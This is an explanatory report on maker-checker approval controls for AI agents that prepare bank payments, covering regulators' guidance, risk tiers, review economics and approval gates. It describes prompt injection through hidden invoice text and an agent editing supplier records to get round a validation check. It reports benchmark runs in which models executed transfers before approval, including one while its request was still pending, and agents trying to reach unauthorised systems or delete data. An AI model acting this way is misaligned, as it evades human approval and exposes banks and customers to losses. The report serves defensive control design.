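# Maker-Checker and Dual-Control Approval for Actions Initiated by AI Agents in Banks

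## How maker-checker works in a bank, and what an AI agent changes

Maker-checker is a rule that keeps any one person in a bank from carrying out a sensitive action alone. The maker prepares and submits the action, such as a payment, a change to a customer's address or the closing of a fraud case. The checker, a separate person or system, approves or rejects it. No one may do both for the same action. Bankers also call this the four-eyes rule.

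Maker-checker is one form of dual control, in which two separate parties must act before something sensitive happens. Dual control also covers two employees who each know half of a vault combination. Dual authorization is dual control applied to a payment, which two different authorized users must approve. All of these are based on segregation of duties, the practice of dividing a process so that no employee controls the whole of it. For example, an employee who can add suppliers to the bank's records should not also pay them, and whoever pays them should not reconcile the account afterwards.

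Banks are starting to give the maker's work to AI agents, which are language-model systems that plan steps and act through tools such as payment, ledger or case-management systems. Whether maker-checker still works when the maker is an AI agent depends on what the checker was there to do.

### One supplier payment, from invoice to reconciliation

Suppose a bank owes $48,000 to a firm that services its cash machines. A clerk in accounts payable compares the invoice with the purchase order and with a branch's confirmation that the work was done. The clerk picks the supplier from the master data (standing records, such as payee account numbers, that later transactions rely on). The clerk then enters the amount and date, attaches the invoice and submits the payment, but no money moves yet.

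Software then validates the entry. It typically checks whether the account number has a valid form, whether the bank has already paid this invoice, whether the payee's name appears on a sanctions list and whether the amount exceeds the clerk's limit. These checks take little computing, so the bank runs them on every payment. But they mostly concern form, so a well-formed payment to the wrong company passes them all.

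A payment that passes goes into a queue. The system locks its fields, records who submitted it and offers it to employees other than the maker who have authority over that amount. This is the approval gate, where the bank's systems hold an action until its conditions are met. A checker opens the payment, compares the payee and amount with the invoice and the purchase order, and approves it, rejects it or sends it back.

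Approval allows release, when the bank commits the action by sending the instruction to a payment network and posting the entry to the ledger. A mistake found before release takes a few minutes to correct. After release, the bank may have to ask the recipient's bank to return the money, and may not get it back.

The last step is reconciliation, in which an employee who neither prepared nor approved the payment compares the ledger with the account statement and investigates any difference. This catches payments that are missing from the ledger or recorded there with a different amount, but not a payment to a fraudster that appears the same in both records.

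A company that pays suppliers through its bank's online channel follows much the same process. A treasury analyst enters the payment, and the bank's system holds it until a treasurer approves it.

### The second person's two jobs

The checker is there partly to catch mistakes. If the clerk gets one payment in 200 wrong, and the checker's catch rate (the share of wrong actions that a checker rejects) is 80 percent, then one payment in 1,000 is wrong and still gets through (0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001). This calculation assumes that whatever misled the clerk is not especially likely to mislead the checker too. A good forgery breaks that assumption because it looks right to both of them.

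The checker also makes fraud require collusion. A clerk who wants to pay a shell company must recruit the checker, who may report the approach. Much of the benefit comes from deterring theft, so a bank cannot measure it by counting rejected payments.

A maker-checker control can catch errors but fail to stop one person from stealing. For example, two clerks who share a password may still catch each other's typing errors, but either can act as both maker and checker. If a checker approves everything unread, the control neither catches errors nor stops a maker from stealing without an accomplice.

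Formal independence is not enough either. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, reviewers of a bank's statistical models need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. A payment checker needs the same three things. A junior employee who cannot refuse a director's payment lacks the standing to act as a real check.

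### An agent in the maker's seat

When an agent replaces the clerk, it reads the invoice from a mailbox, finds the purchase order, looks up the supplier, fills in the payment and writes a note for the checker. Banks have used software to prepare payments for decades, but that software follows steps a programmer fixed in advance, while an agent chooses its own. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and Banks* distinguishes automation, which speeds up work, from delegation, for which a bank must decide which responsibilities to hand to software and under what conditions.

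The most obvious change is volume. In an illustrative case, a checker who spends three minutes on each payment and six hours a day on checking can review 120 payments, enough for three clerks who prepare 40 each. An agent that prepares 3,000 a day would need 25 such checkers. With only one, each payment would get about seven seconds. The same mismatch arises generally, because an agent speeds up preparation but not human checking. The agent's speed also means that a fault that begins in the morning can affect thousands of payments before anyone reconciles the account.

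An agent's errors can also be more clustered than a person's. People tend to make scattered slips, such as a wrong digit or date, but an agent that misreads one supplier's new invoice layout may misread every invoice in that layout. Consider batches of 400 payments with an average error rate of half a percent, or two errors per batch. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and a batch with ten errors is very rare. If instead a single fault spoils either all 400 payments or none, one batch in 200 is entirely wrong and the rest are clean. The average is still two errors per batch, but the standard deviation is about 28. Real agents will fall somewhere between these extremes. A bank can't tell from the average error rate alone which extreme its agent is closer to, and a long run of clean batches is weak evidence that the next one is clean.

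Payment notes also become less useful to the checker. A hurried clerk leaves signs of haste, such as an empty reference field or a comment reading "as per email", and experienced checkers learn to slow down when they see them. A language model can write a complete and orderly explanation for a wrong payment as easily as for a right one, so a well-written note is little evidence that the payment is correct.

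When the maker is an AI agent, a fraudster can attack it through the documents it processes. A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and it can mistake the material for instructions. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. For example, a fraudster can add a line to an invoice, in white text on a white page, that directs the payment to another account. Forged letters have always deceived some clerks, but the clerk and the checker saw the same letter. With hidden text, the agent may act on words the checker cannot see.

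An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, argues that an agent may take an unexpected action in pursuit of its assigned goal, that the resulting weakness may be hard to spot at the time, and that problems can compound as the agent keeps working. Suppose validation rejects the cash-machine payment because the account on the invoice differs from the one on file. An agent with permission to edit supplier records might change the supplier's record to match the invoice and resubmit the payment. Every field would then agree, so a checker who reviewed only the payment would miss the change. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for technology governance and audit, says in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) that auditors who used to test individual steps must, with agents,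 also test the whole sequence, including unexpected paths.

Finally, an agent has no personal stake in the outcome, so the threat of losing a job, licence or liberty that restrains a clerk does not deter it. It also has no personal debts that might tempt it to steal, and in that narrow sense it is a safer maker than some people. The risk of deliberate fraud moves to the employee who writes its instructions, the administrator who sets its permissions and the outsider who sends it documents. If an employee tells the agent to pay a supplier and then approves the payment it prepares, the log lists two parties even though one person decided everything. To keep the barrier against collusion, a bank has to count whoever directed the agent as a maker and bar that person from approving.

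### Which assumptions survive

Several parts of maker-checker do not depend on the maker being human. The approval gate can hold an agent's payment as it holds a clerk's, provided the agent has its own login, no approval rights and no other way to release payments. Reconciliation still works if the agent that prepares payments takes no part in it. A checker can still compare a payment with the purchase order if the purchase order comes directly from the bank's records and not from the agent's summary of them.

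Other assumptions behind maker-checker fail when the maker is an AI agent, or hold only if the bank does extra work. The process assumed that makers worked slowly enough for checkers to keep up, made mostly unrelated errors, and faced personal consequences for their actions. It also assumed that a checker with doubts could ask the maker. A clerk can usually recall where an account number came from. An agent will answer the same question, but it generates that answer when asked, and the answer may not match what it did, so the checker needs a log of the agent's actual steps.

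An AI agent therefore makes it harder for the second person to catch mistakes, because that job depends on human attention, and an agent multiplies the attention needed without increasing the amount available. The second person's other job, acting as a barrier against collusion, can survive largely intact because it depends on identities and permissions that a bank can enforce in software.

### Where large banks stand in late 2026

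Large banks have moved beyond chatbots to their own AI agents. Almazora (2026) reported in July, in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, that major US banks were assigning agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management. The headline of PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026) indicates how widespread pilots are, although a pilot may not let agents move money.

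PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) gives an example from BNY, a large US custody bank. A fund manager in Hong Kong emails at 2 a.m. New York time about a transfer that has not settled, and a software agent can read the message and pull the records. The article adds that neither BNY nor DBS, a Singapore bank that also uses agents in its back office, lets them act without restriction. Reading the email and collecting records doesn't change the ledger, but sending a corrected transfer would, so the bank has to decide who approves it.

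Banks are stricter with agents that they do not run. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or blocked third-party agents because they struggle to tell activity that a customer authorised from the work of a rogue agent, as Daly reported in October. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) describes a common policy of letting outside agents see customer accounts but not move money on their own. A bank can more easily identify its own agent, since it can issue the agent's credentials and record every call the agent makes, but the checker must still decide whether the action is right.

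### The US position

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and it became the standard US guidance on models in banking. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes both from the scope of the new guidance.

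The guidance covers a statistical fraud score that screens the supplier payment, because the score is a model. Oddly, it does not cover the agent that prepared the payment. It would not cover a plain rules engine doing the same job either, because the agencies also exclude deterministic software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

Banks still have to control tools that the guidance does not cover. The agencies add, in the footnote that excludes agentic AI, that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for these tools. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that the tools remain subject to the general expectations for banking organisations.

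The guidance is not binding in any case. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not bring supervisory criticism. But in another footnote, the Federal Reserve and its counterparts keep the right to act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank therefore has a general duty to run its payment agent safely, but no federal model guidance on how to do so. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, complains that bankers are left to sort out many of the concerns about agents on their own.

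In April the agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI, "in the near future". The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* noted in June that such a request gathers views before agencies decide whether to act, and imposes no rules. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to December 2, lists no such request, though the agencies may have published one elsewhere.

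Supervisors have meanwhile gone ahead with their examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for the state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI. One question was whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems.

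The most detailed federal text so far followed on November 4, when the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners that explicitly covers payments. Following an executive order, the government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, regardless of how capable a system is. The framework suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow, and that banks may classify risk by those consequences, by how much agency they transfer and by the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

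The framework also separates two kinds of human involvement, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Human-in-the-loop generally means that a person reviews and approves an action before the system executes it, as a human checker does. Human-on-the-loop means that a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The OCC would let the choice vary with the potential consequences, the agent's autonomy, the volume of work and how far the bank can reverse the action. The framework sets no expectations for banks, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports, so it does not require a bank to have a person approve an agent's payment before it is executed.

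## Sorting agent actions by value, reversibility and customer impact

The OCC's framework leaves each bank to decide which of its agents' actions need a person's approval. Deciding separately for each payment would take about as much work as approving it. A bank can instead group actions into tiers and set one approval rule for each tier. Five tiers cover the range from no human involvement to a ban.

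| Tier | What must happen before release | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Software checks only | Looking up an account balance |
| Automatic with later review | Software checks only; a person examines some or all of the actions afterwards | Refunding a $400 charge to a customer's account at the same bank |
| One human approval | One person who did not direct the agent approves | Wiring $4,000 to a supplier the bank has paid before |
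| Two human approvals | Two such people approve separately | Wiring $50,000 |
| Forbidden | Nothing can release it, because the agent has no permission to attempt it | Raising the agent's own payment limit |

Software outside the agent should assign the tier, using facts the bank can verify, such as the type of action, the amount, the payment network and how long the payee has been on file. If the agent classified its own actions, a hidden instruction in an invoice could cause it to put a payment in a tier with lighter checks. An agent may also attempt an action that nobody listed, so any action that fits no tier should go to a person by default.

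The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance from a Singapore government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), for organizations of all kinds that use agents. It recommends enforcing limits through access controls that stop an agent from calling a tool, rather than through prompts that tell it not to. For the forbidden tier, this means the agent's login should lack permission for those actions. An instruction such as "never change your own limit" is weaker because a language model may ignore it.

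The framework includes an example of tiers from Dayos, which sells automation software and uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, are now fully automated, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly. For another 30 percent, including updates to the chart of accounts, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include changes to security and permissions.

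The case study gives the money saved on software licences ($121,000 a year) but no error rates, so it is evidence that a company can run such a scheme, but not that Dayos sorted the actions correctly. A bank would probably sort at least one of them differently. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor can read messages or make payments before anyone notices, and a second reset does not undo that.

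### Measuring the three dimensions

Value is the most that the bank or its customer could lose from one wrong action. For a payment, this is usually the amount. For other actions, it depends on what the action makes possible. Raising a customer's credit limit by $10,000 exposes the bank to a $10,000 loss, although no money moves at the time. Changing a supplier's account number exposes every later payment to that supplier until someone notices. If the supplier bills $48,000 a month and would complain after two missing payments, the change has a value of $96,000. A system that recorded its value as zero because it is not a payment would put it in the wrong tier.

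Reversibility is how fully, how fast and at what cost the bank can undo an action. It has three parts that a bank can measure:

- The time window is how long the bank has before undoing the action becomes impossible or much harder.
- The cost covers staff time, fees, and any compensation.
- The counterparty is whoever must cooperate, such as another bank, a supplier or a court.

A bank can usually reverse a mistaken refund to its own customer with a ledger entry, at little cost and without asking another institution, as long as the customer has not withdrawn the money. A mistaken wire is harder to reverse because the receiving bank has to agree to return the money, and the recipient may have moved it on within hours.

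The bank can combine these into a recoverable share, r, using its own records. Suppose it sent $5 million in misdirected wires over several years, got $1.1 million back and spent $100,000 recovering it. Then r is (1.1 − 0.1) / 5, or 0.2. The bank should calculate r separately for each type of payment, because an average over refunds and wires would not be accurate for either.

Some actions look reversible inside the bank's systems but have effects outside them. IMDA warns that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers later obligations, such as a contract or a sale, and contrasts an agent that schedules meetings with one that emails outside parties. If an agent wrongly marks a mortgage application as declined, staff can correct the record, but if the system has already sent the rejection letter, the applicant may have lost the house they were trying to buy.

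Customer impact is the harm an action does to customers, including non-financial harm. An agent that wrongly freezes a current account takes no money but may leave the customer unable to pay rent or buy food. A bank can record how many customers an action affects, for how long, and what they cannot do in the meantime. Three grades are probably enough: no noticeable effect, an inconvenience such as a duplicate letter, and a serious effect such as losing access to money or being reported to the authorities. The bank cannot measure harm precisely enough to justify finer scores.

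Assigning tiers assumes that the bank can list what the agent might do. IMDA treats the scope of an agent's actions as a separate factor in how much harm it can cause, and asks whether the agent can only read data or also change it, and whether it has a few predefined tools or many. An agent with six payment tools can take six kinds of action, and the bank can assign a tier to each. Some agents operate a computer by clicking and typing, as a person would. Such an agent can do almost anything its login allows, so the bank can't list its actions in advance. The bank therefore has to limit an agent to a few defined tools before it can use tiers.

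### When a review is worth its cost

For actions with a clear money value, a bank can decide whether to require an approval by comparing the loss it would prevent with what it costs. The bank should review an action before release when

p × L × (1 − r) × d > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, r is the share of the loss that the bank can recover, d is the checker's catch rate and c is the cost of one review.

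The rule is an expected-value calculation. An action is wrong with probability p, and without a review, each wrong action costs the bank L × (1 − r). A checker who catches a share d of wrong actions prevents that share of the loss. IMDA also treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact but gives no formula.

Take a review that lasts three minutes, by a checker who costs the bank $80 an hour. Then c is $4. For a $400 refund with a 1 percent chance of error, a recoverable share of 0.9 and a catch rate of 0.7, the benefit of a review is

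0.01 × $400 × 0.1 × 0.7 = $0.28

The bank would spend $4 to save 28 cents, so it should let the refund go through. For a $50,000 wire with a 0.5 percent chance of error, a recoverable share of 0.2 and the same catch rate, the benefit is

0.005 × $50,000 × 0.8 × 0.7 = $140

This is 35 times the cost of the review, even though the wire is half as likely to be wrong as the refund.

The refund belongs in the tier with later review, not the fully automatic one, because a recoverable share of 0.9 is only realistic if someone finds the error while the money is still there. If the bank finds only half of its wrong refunds in time, r falls to 0.45 and the benefit of a review before release rises to $1.54. That is still below $4, but the bank's average loss per refund rises from 40 cents to $2.20. Checking a sample of refunds each day is a cheap way to keep r high.

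A review covers its cost once the amount reaches c / (p × (1 − r) × d). With the figures above, that is about $5,700 for refunds and $1,430 for wires.

It also shows when a second approval is worthwhile. The second checker can only catch errors that the first one missed, which are 30 percent of the total if d is 0.7. If the second checker catches 70 percent of those, a second approval pays for itself on wires above about $4,800. But the second checker tends to miss the same errors as the first. If the second catches only 10 percent of what the first missed, the threshold rises to about $33,000.

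### Where the arithmetic fails

The rule compares averages, which are a poor guide to losses a bank could not survive. Consider a bank with $300 million of capital and a $400 million payment that its agent has a one-in-100-million chance of getting wrong. With the same recoverable share and catch rate as for the wire, a review is worth $2.24, so the bank should skip it under the rule. But one error would cost the bank $320 million after recoveries, more than its capital. The bank should therefore require two approvals above a fixed amount, based on what it can afford to lose, regardless of the calculation.

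Small actions can also add up to a large loss if one fault affects all of them. An agent that misreads the refund policy might issue 3,000 wrong refunds of $400 in a day, for a total of $1.2 million. If r stayed at 0.9, the bank would lose $120,000. But r would probably fall, because staff could not chase 3,000 refunds before customers spent the money. At an r of 0.5, the loss would be $600,000. A cap on the daily total would be a cheaper way to prevent this than reviewing each refund.

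A more common problem is that the bank does not know p, especially for a new agent. It can still safely automate the $400 refund, but it has no good basis for automating the $50,000 wire. Reviewing the refund is worthwhile only if the agent gets more than one refund in seven wrong, and a short trial would reveal an agent that bad. Reviewing the wire is worthwhile unless the agent gets fewer than one in 7,000 wrong. To be 95 percent confident of an error rate that low, the bank would need about 21,000 wires in a row without an error, and even that figure holds only if the agent's errors are independent, which they often are not.

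The value of p for a given agent can also change, such as when a supplier redesigns its invoices or the vendor updates the model. A fraudster who finds wording that reliably misleads the agent can raise p to nearly 1 for the payments they target while barely changing the average over all payments.

When a bank has no reliable number for p, IMDA's list of factors that make errors more likely can help it rank agents. The factors are how freely the agent chooses its own steps, how complex the task is, whether the agent reads material from outside the organization, whether an outside party supplies the agent, and how many agents interact. The bank should assume a higher p for an agent that pays invoices from a public mailbox than for one that moves money between the bank's own accounts, because the first is more exposed to outside material. IMDA also suggests requiring approval for atypical behavior,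 such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. In a bank, an invoice for twice what a supplier usually charges would similarly need a person's approval, even if the amount were below the normal threshold.

The rule works worst for harms that have no price. Wrongly freezing an account costs the bank almost nothing, since staff can lift the freeze in a minute, so L is close to zero and the rule would make freezes automatic. Setting a minimum tier is simpler and easier to defend than assigning the harm a made-up price, say $500 for each customer locked out. For example, the bank could require at least one human approval for any action that cuts a customer off from money or sends an adverse decision to a third party.

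Approval rules for freezing an account need more care, because waiting can also do harm. If a thief has taken over the account, an hour in an approval queue may be long enough to empty it. A bank could let the agent impose a two-hour hold by itself and require a person to approve anything longer. This would keep a thief from using the delay to empty the account, and an innocent customer would lose access for at most two hours without a human decision.

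Irreversible actions could also have a minimum tier, but a broad definition of "irreversible" would cover too many actions. IMDA's framework lists making payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, alongside permanently deleting data and sending communications. Applied literally, this list would send every $400 refund to a checker. Elsewhere, the framework describes requiring approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a predefined amount. This approach fits banking better, provided the threshold depends on how much the bank could recover.

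### The Financial Stability Board's practices

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard setters, published a consultation draft of 12 practices for financial institutions, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. On human oversight, the draft suggests controls on agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' funds. One is "human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value". Another is to restrict agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment. The draft also suggests defining which actions are prohibited and which need approval, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the scope that people originally set for the agent.

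The draft does not specify an amount or when a bank should require two approvals instead of one. The FSB cannot bind banks, but in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors, so a large bank has reason to be ready to explain its thresholds.

The final report, published on October 15, is stricter about agents. It calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A trigger could be a value threshold, but it could also be a new payee, an unusual amount or a serious effect on a customer. The Reuters story does not mention the June draft's wording on transactions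 above a certain value, so a bank that quotes that wording should attribute it to the draft. The 12 practices remain voluntary, and DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes that firms can adapt them to their size, complexity and risk exposure.

The FSB also dropped a June recommendation to treat agents as "synthetic employees" as their use grows. In its final report, it instead asks firms to recognize that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A clerk's payment limit is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for an agent. A bank that lets a clerk pay up to, say, $10,000 without approval chose that limit for someone who makes scattered mistakes in 40 payments a day, whereas an agent may prepare 3,000.

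The final report also supports using permissions to enforce the forbidden tier. In one of DIGIT's case studies, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no authority to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

In response to the FSB's draft, JPMorganChase said it was strongly aligned with the board's approach, and the Global Financial Markets Association welcomed the consultation and the FSB's leadership (GFMA, 2026). Stephen T, an individual respondent, called the 12 practices well structured but asked for additions that would turn them into controls an examiner could test. One proposed addition was a time limit for shutting an agent down completely, because, according to the draft, overriding or remedying an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible". Such a limit would matter most in the automatic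 tiers, where nobody sees an action before release.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought retaining overall accountability was more important than individual approvals. That is a reasonable objection to requiring human approval for every action, but it is less persuasive for large wire transfers, because holding an executive accountable afterwards does not recover the money.

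The FSB's draft asks firms to consider proportionality in applying its practices, which is a reason not to use a single dollar threshold for all payments. With the figures used earlier, a bank that reviewed everything above $5,000 would miss wires worth reviewing between $1,430 and $5,000 and waste effort on refunds between $5,000 and $5,700. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as error rates and recoveries change, and anyone who knows it can avoid review by splitting a payment into smaller ones unless the bank also limits the total.

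These problems are reasons to set a separate threshold for each type of payment and revise it regularly, which the FSB's draft allows. They are weaker reasons to replace thresholds with a risk score. The bank can verify a payment's amount, the approval gate can enforce a limit on it, and an auditor can test whether the gate did so. A risk score depends on an estimate of p, which is the number the bank knows least about and an attacker has the most reason to distort. A bank can still use a score to send additional payments to a checker, as long as a low score never exempts a payment above the threshold.

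## Holding an action until approval, and releasing only what was approved

The approval gate holds a wire until a person approves it, then makes sure the bank sends the same wire that person saw. Without that hold, a rule that a $4,000 wire needs one human approval has no effect.

Suppose an AI agent wants to wire $4,000 to a supplier the bank has paid before. The payment goes through six steps:

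1. The agent proposes the payment. It fills in fixed fields, such as the payee's account number and the amount, and submits them. Its login lets it do nothing else with a payment except check its status or withdraw it.
2. Fixed rules outside the agent assign the payment to a tier.
3. The gate holds the payment and stores a copy that nobody can edit. If the agent finds a mistake, it has to withdraw the payment and submit a new one.
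4. A checker who did not direct the agent approves or rejects the stored copy, and the gate records who decided and when.
5. The gate confirms that the approval is valid. Just before release, it compares the payment with the approved copy, field by field, and checks that the approval is still in force. It also runs the rules again.
6. The system releases the payment and records it, with the proposal, the approval and the result under one reference number.

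The fifth step runs the rules again because days can pass between approval and release. If a checker approves a payment on Friday that is due on Tuesday, the government may add the supplier to a sanctions list over the weekend, or other payments may use up a shared daily cap. A gate that ran its rules only on Friday would still send the money.

### Singapore's version of the gate

On July 3, 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a similar design called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). It developed the framework with a group of financial institutions and fintech firms. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a law firm's summary, SAFR has four components:

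- Agent identity matches each proposed action to a registered agent before anything else happens.
- The controls repository holds the institution's rules, which can come from its policies, from regulations or from limits that users set.
- The disposition engine compares the action with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
- The audit log keeps a record of every decision that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

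The components share a single record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. When an action is escalated to a person, the bank still has to decide what that person's approval covers and how long it lasts.

Firms have tested SAFR in payments and treasury operations, wealth management, compliance reviews and client engagement, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). In the payments case, agents carried out routine transactions within preset mandates. Rajah & Tann Asia mentions efficiency gains but gives no error rates, so it is hard to judge how many wrong payments the checkpoint stopped or how many correct ones it delayed.

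SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not predict what future guidance will require. But separate MAS guidelines hold financial institutions accountable for the AI in services they deliver, including third-party AI, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported in October. So a Singapore bank that buys its payment agent from a vendor remains accountable for what the agent does.

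### What happens when the agent has to police itself

A simpler alternative is to tell the agent to wait for approval and trust it to do so. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a benchmark published in October, tested how well this works using 50 tasks at two simulated banks. Four models each tried every task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts.

In half of the tasks, the agent works with a manager, simulated by a language model, who can grant or refuse requests in an approval queue. Rupawalla audited nine of these tasks, covering fee waivers, and loan payments, transfers and draws above $25,000. The agent was supposed to confirm that it had approval before acting, but the simulated bank's tools would carry out the action without approval, so the only safeguard was the agent's own compliance.

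| Model | Attempts that carried out a covered action | Attempts that breached the approval rule | No prior approval | Above the approved amount | Below the approved amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64 | 17 (27%) | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63 | 13 (21%) | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 11 (18%) | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one task, Gemini had to release money from a customer's reserve to cover a roof repair. The manager approved $43,650 at 9:25. Gemini then found evidence that supported $51,800 and asked for approval of the larger sum. At 9:37 it checked the new request and read that it was still pending, but 85 seconds later it transferred the $51,800 anyway. The manager approved that amount at 9:42, about three minutes after the transfer.

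The agent transferred the $51,800 before it could know that the manager would agree. The evidence supported that amount and the manager did agree, so someone who checked only the final balance would not notice the early transfer. In another attempt at the same task, Gemini waited for the approval, made the same transfer and got full marks. With a gate, the control would not have depended on whether the agent chose to wait. At 9:38 the only approval on file was for $43,650, so the gate would have blocked the larger transfer.

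Grok had no breaches in 67 attempts, which is encouraging but doesn't make it safe to remove the approval gate. Even if the attempts were independent, that result would be consistent with a true breach rate of about 4 percent. They were repeated attempts at nine tasks, so the uncertainty is larger. The audit also covered only formal approvals of certain actions. In a separate case, a customer wanted to keep some money for payroll and use the rest to pay down a credit line, but had not said how much to keep. In one attempt, Grok put all $10,105.91 into the customer's operating account while stating that it had no payroll figure.

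A simulated bank can show that a failure is possible and under what conditions. Rupawalla could replay the same situation eight times and compare every action with the approvals on file at that moment, which would be hard to do with real customers' money. The results show that capable models sometimes act without approval even after reading that a request is pending.

These results don't show how often this would happen at a real bank. Rupawalla wrote the tasks with help from language models, including some of those tested, and one of the four models, Grok, also played the manager. Two tasks produced 12 of Sol's 13 breaches, so a bank with different work could see a much higher or lower rate. Rupawalla has kept the test environments private to stop models from training on them, so outsiders can't easily check whether small changes to the tasks would change the results.

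### What a fixed check adds

Bank-World had no gate, so it cannot show how much one would help. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) compared the same models with and without a fixed check on their payments. It replayed 4,371 messages to 14 models. People had written the messages in a public contest to trick a payment agent at a simulated bank. Without the check, the bank attempted any transfer the model requested. With the check, a program first compared the transfer with a written policy on payees and amounts.

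At the levels where the policy allowed some payees and not others, the models without the check paid a forbidden payee in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about 0.2 percent. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 runs. Among the 68,970 runs that had a counterpart in the other condition, it happened in 105 without the check and none with it. The models requested payments about equally often in both conditions, so the improvement came from the check rather than from more cautious models.

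The check refused only 187 of the 25,640 transfers that the models requested, mostly because of the payee. Since every message came from someone attacking the agent, the study can't show how often the check would block a legitimate payment.

The zero is not very surprising, because a program that compares a payee with a list can let an unlisted payee through only if the program has a bug, the list is wrong or the payment takes another route. Uchibeke acknowledges that such checks fail when the policy is wrong or something can bypass them. Many runs reused messages from the same contest sessions, so Uchibeke gives an upper bound of 0.38 percent per session instead of claiming a rate of zero. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, which is a reason for caution, but others can recompute the main counts from the released data.

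Five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden payee even without the check. A bank that chose one of those models and skipped the check would be relying on results from one set of messages, and the next version of the model might behave differently. The check's rule stays the same when the bank changes models.

A fixed check still cannot tell whether the bank owes the money, so the gate also needs a checker for payments above the threshold.

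### No second way to send money

The gate protects only the payments that go through it. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) sets out payment controls for a fictional bank's AI assistant, and requires that the agent have no credential that bypasses the gate. The framework has not been tested empirically, but if the agent can send money directly, the bank is again relying on the agent to choose the route with the check.

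An agent can get such a credential by accident. A team in a hurry may run the agent under the login of an employee with approval rights, which lets it approve its own payments. The agent may share an account with older software that sends payment files straight to the network. Or it may have permission to edit the database where the gate stores approvals, and could then mark a payment as approved without contacting a checker.

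It is safest if only the release service holds the key that the payment network accepts. An agent that makes a mistake or is hijacked can then submit bad proposals, but it can't release them. The bank can test this by attempting a payment with the agent's login through every known route and confirming that each attempt fails. It should repeat the test whenever it connects a new system, which may add another route.

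A company that pays suppliers through a bank's online channel can create the same problem. If its treasurer lends an agent a personal login, the bank cannot tell the agent's approval from the treasurer's. The head of MAS has warned consumers against sharing their financial logins with agents (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*), and the warning applies at least as well to someone who can approve a company's payments.

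### What one approval covers

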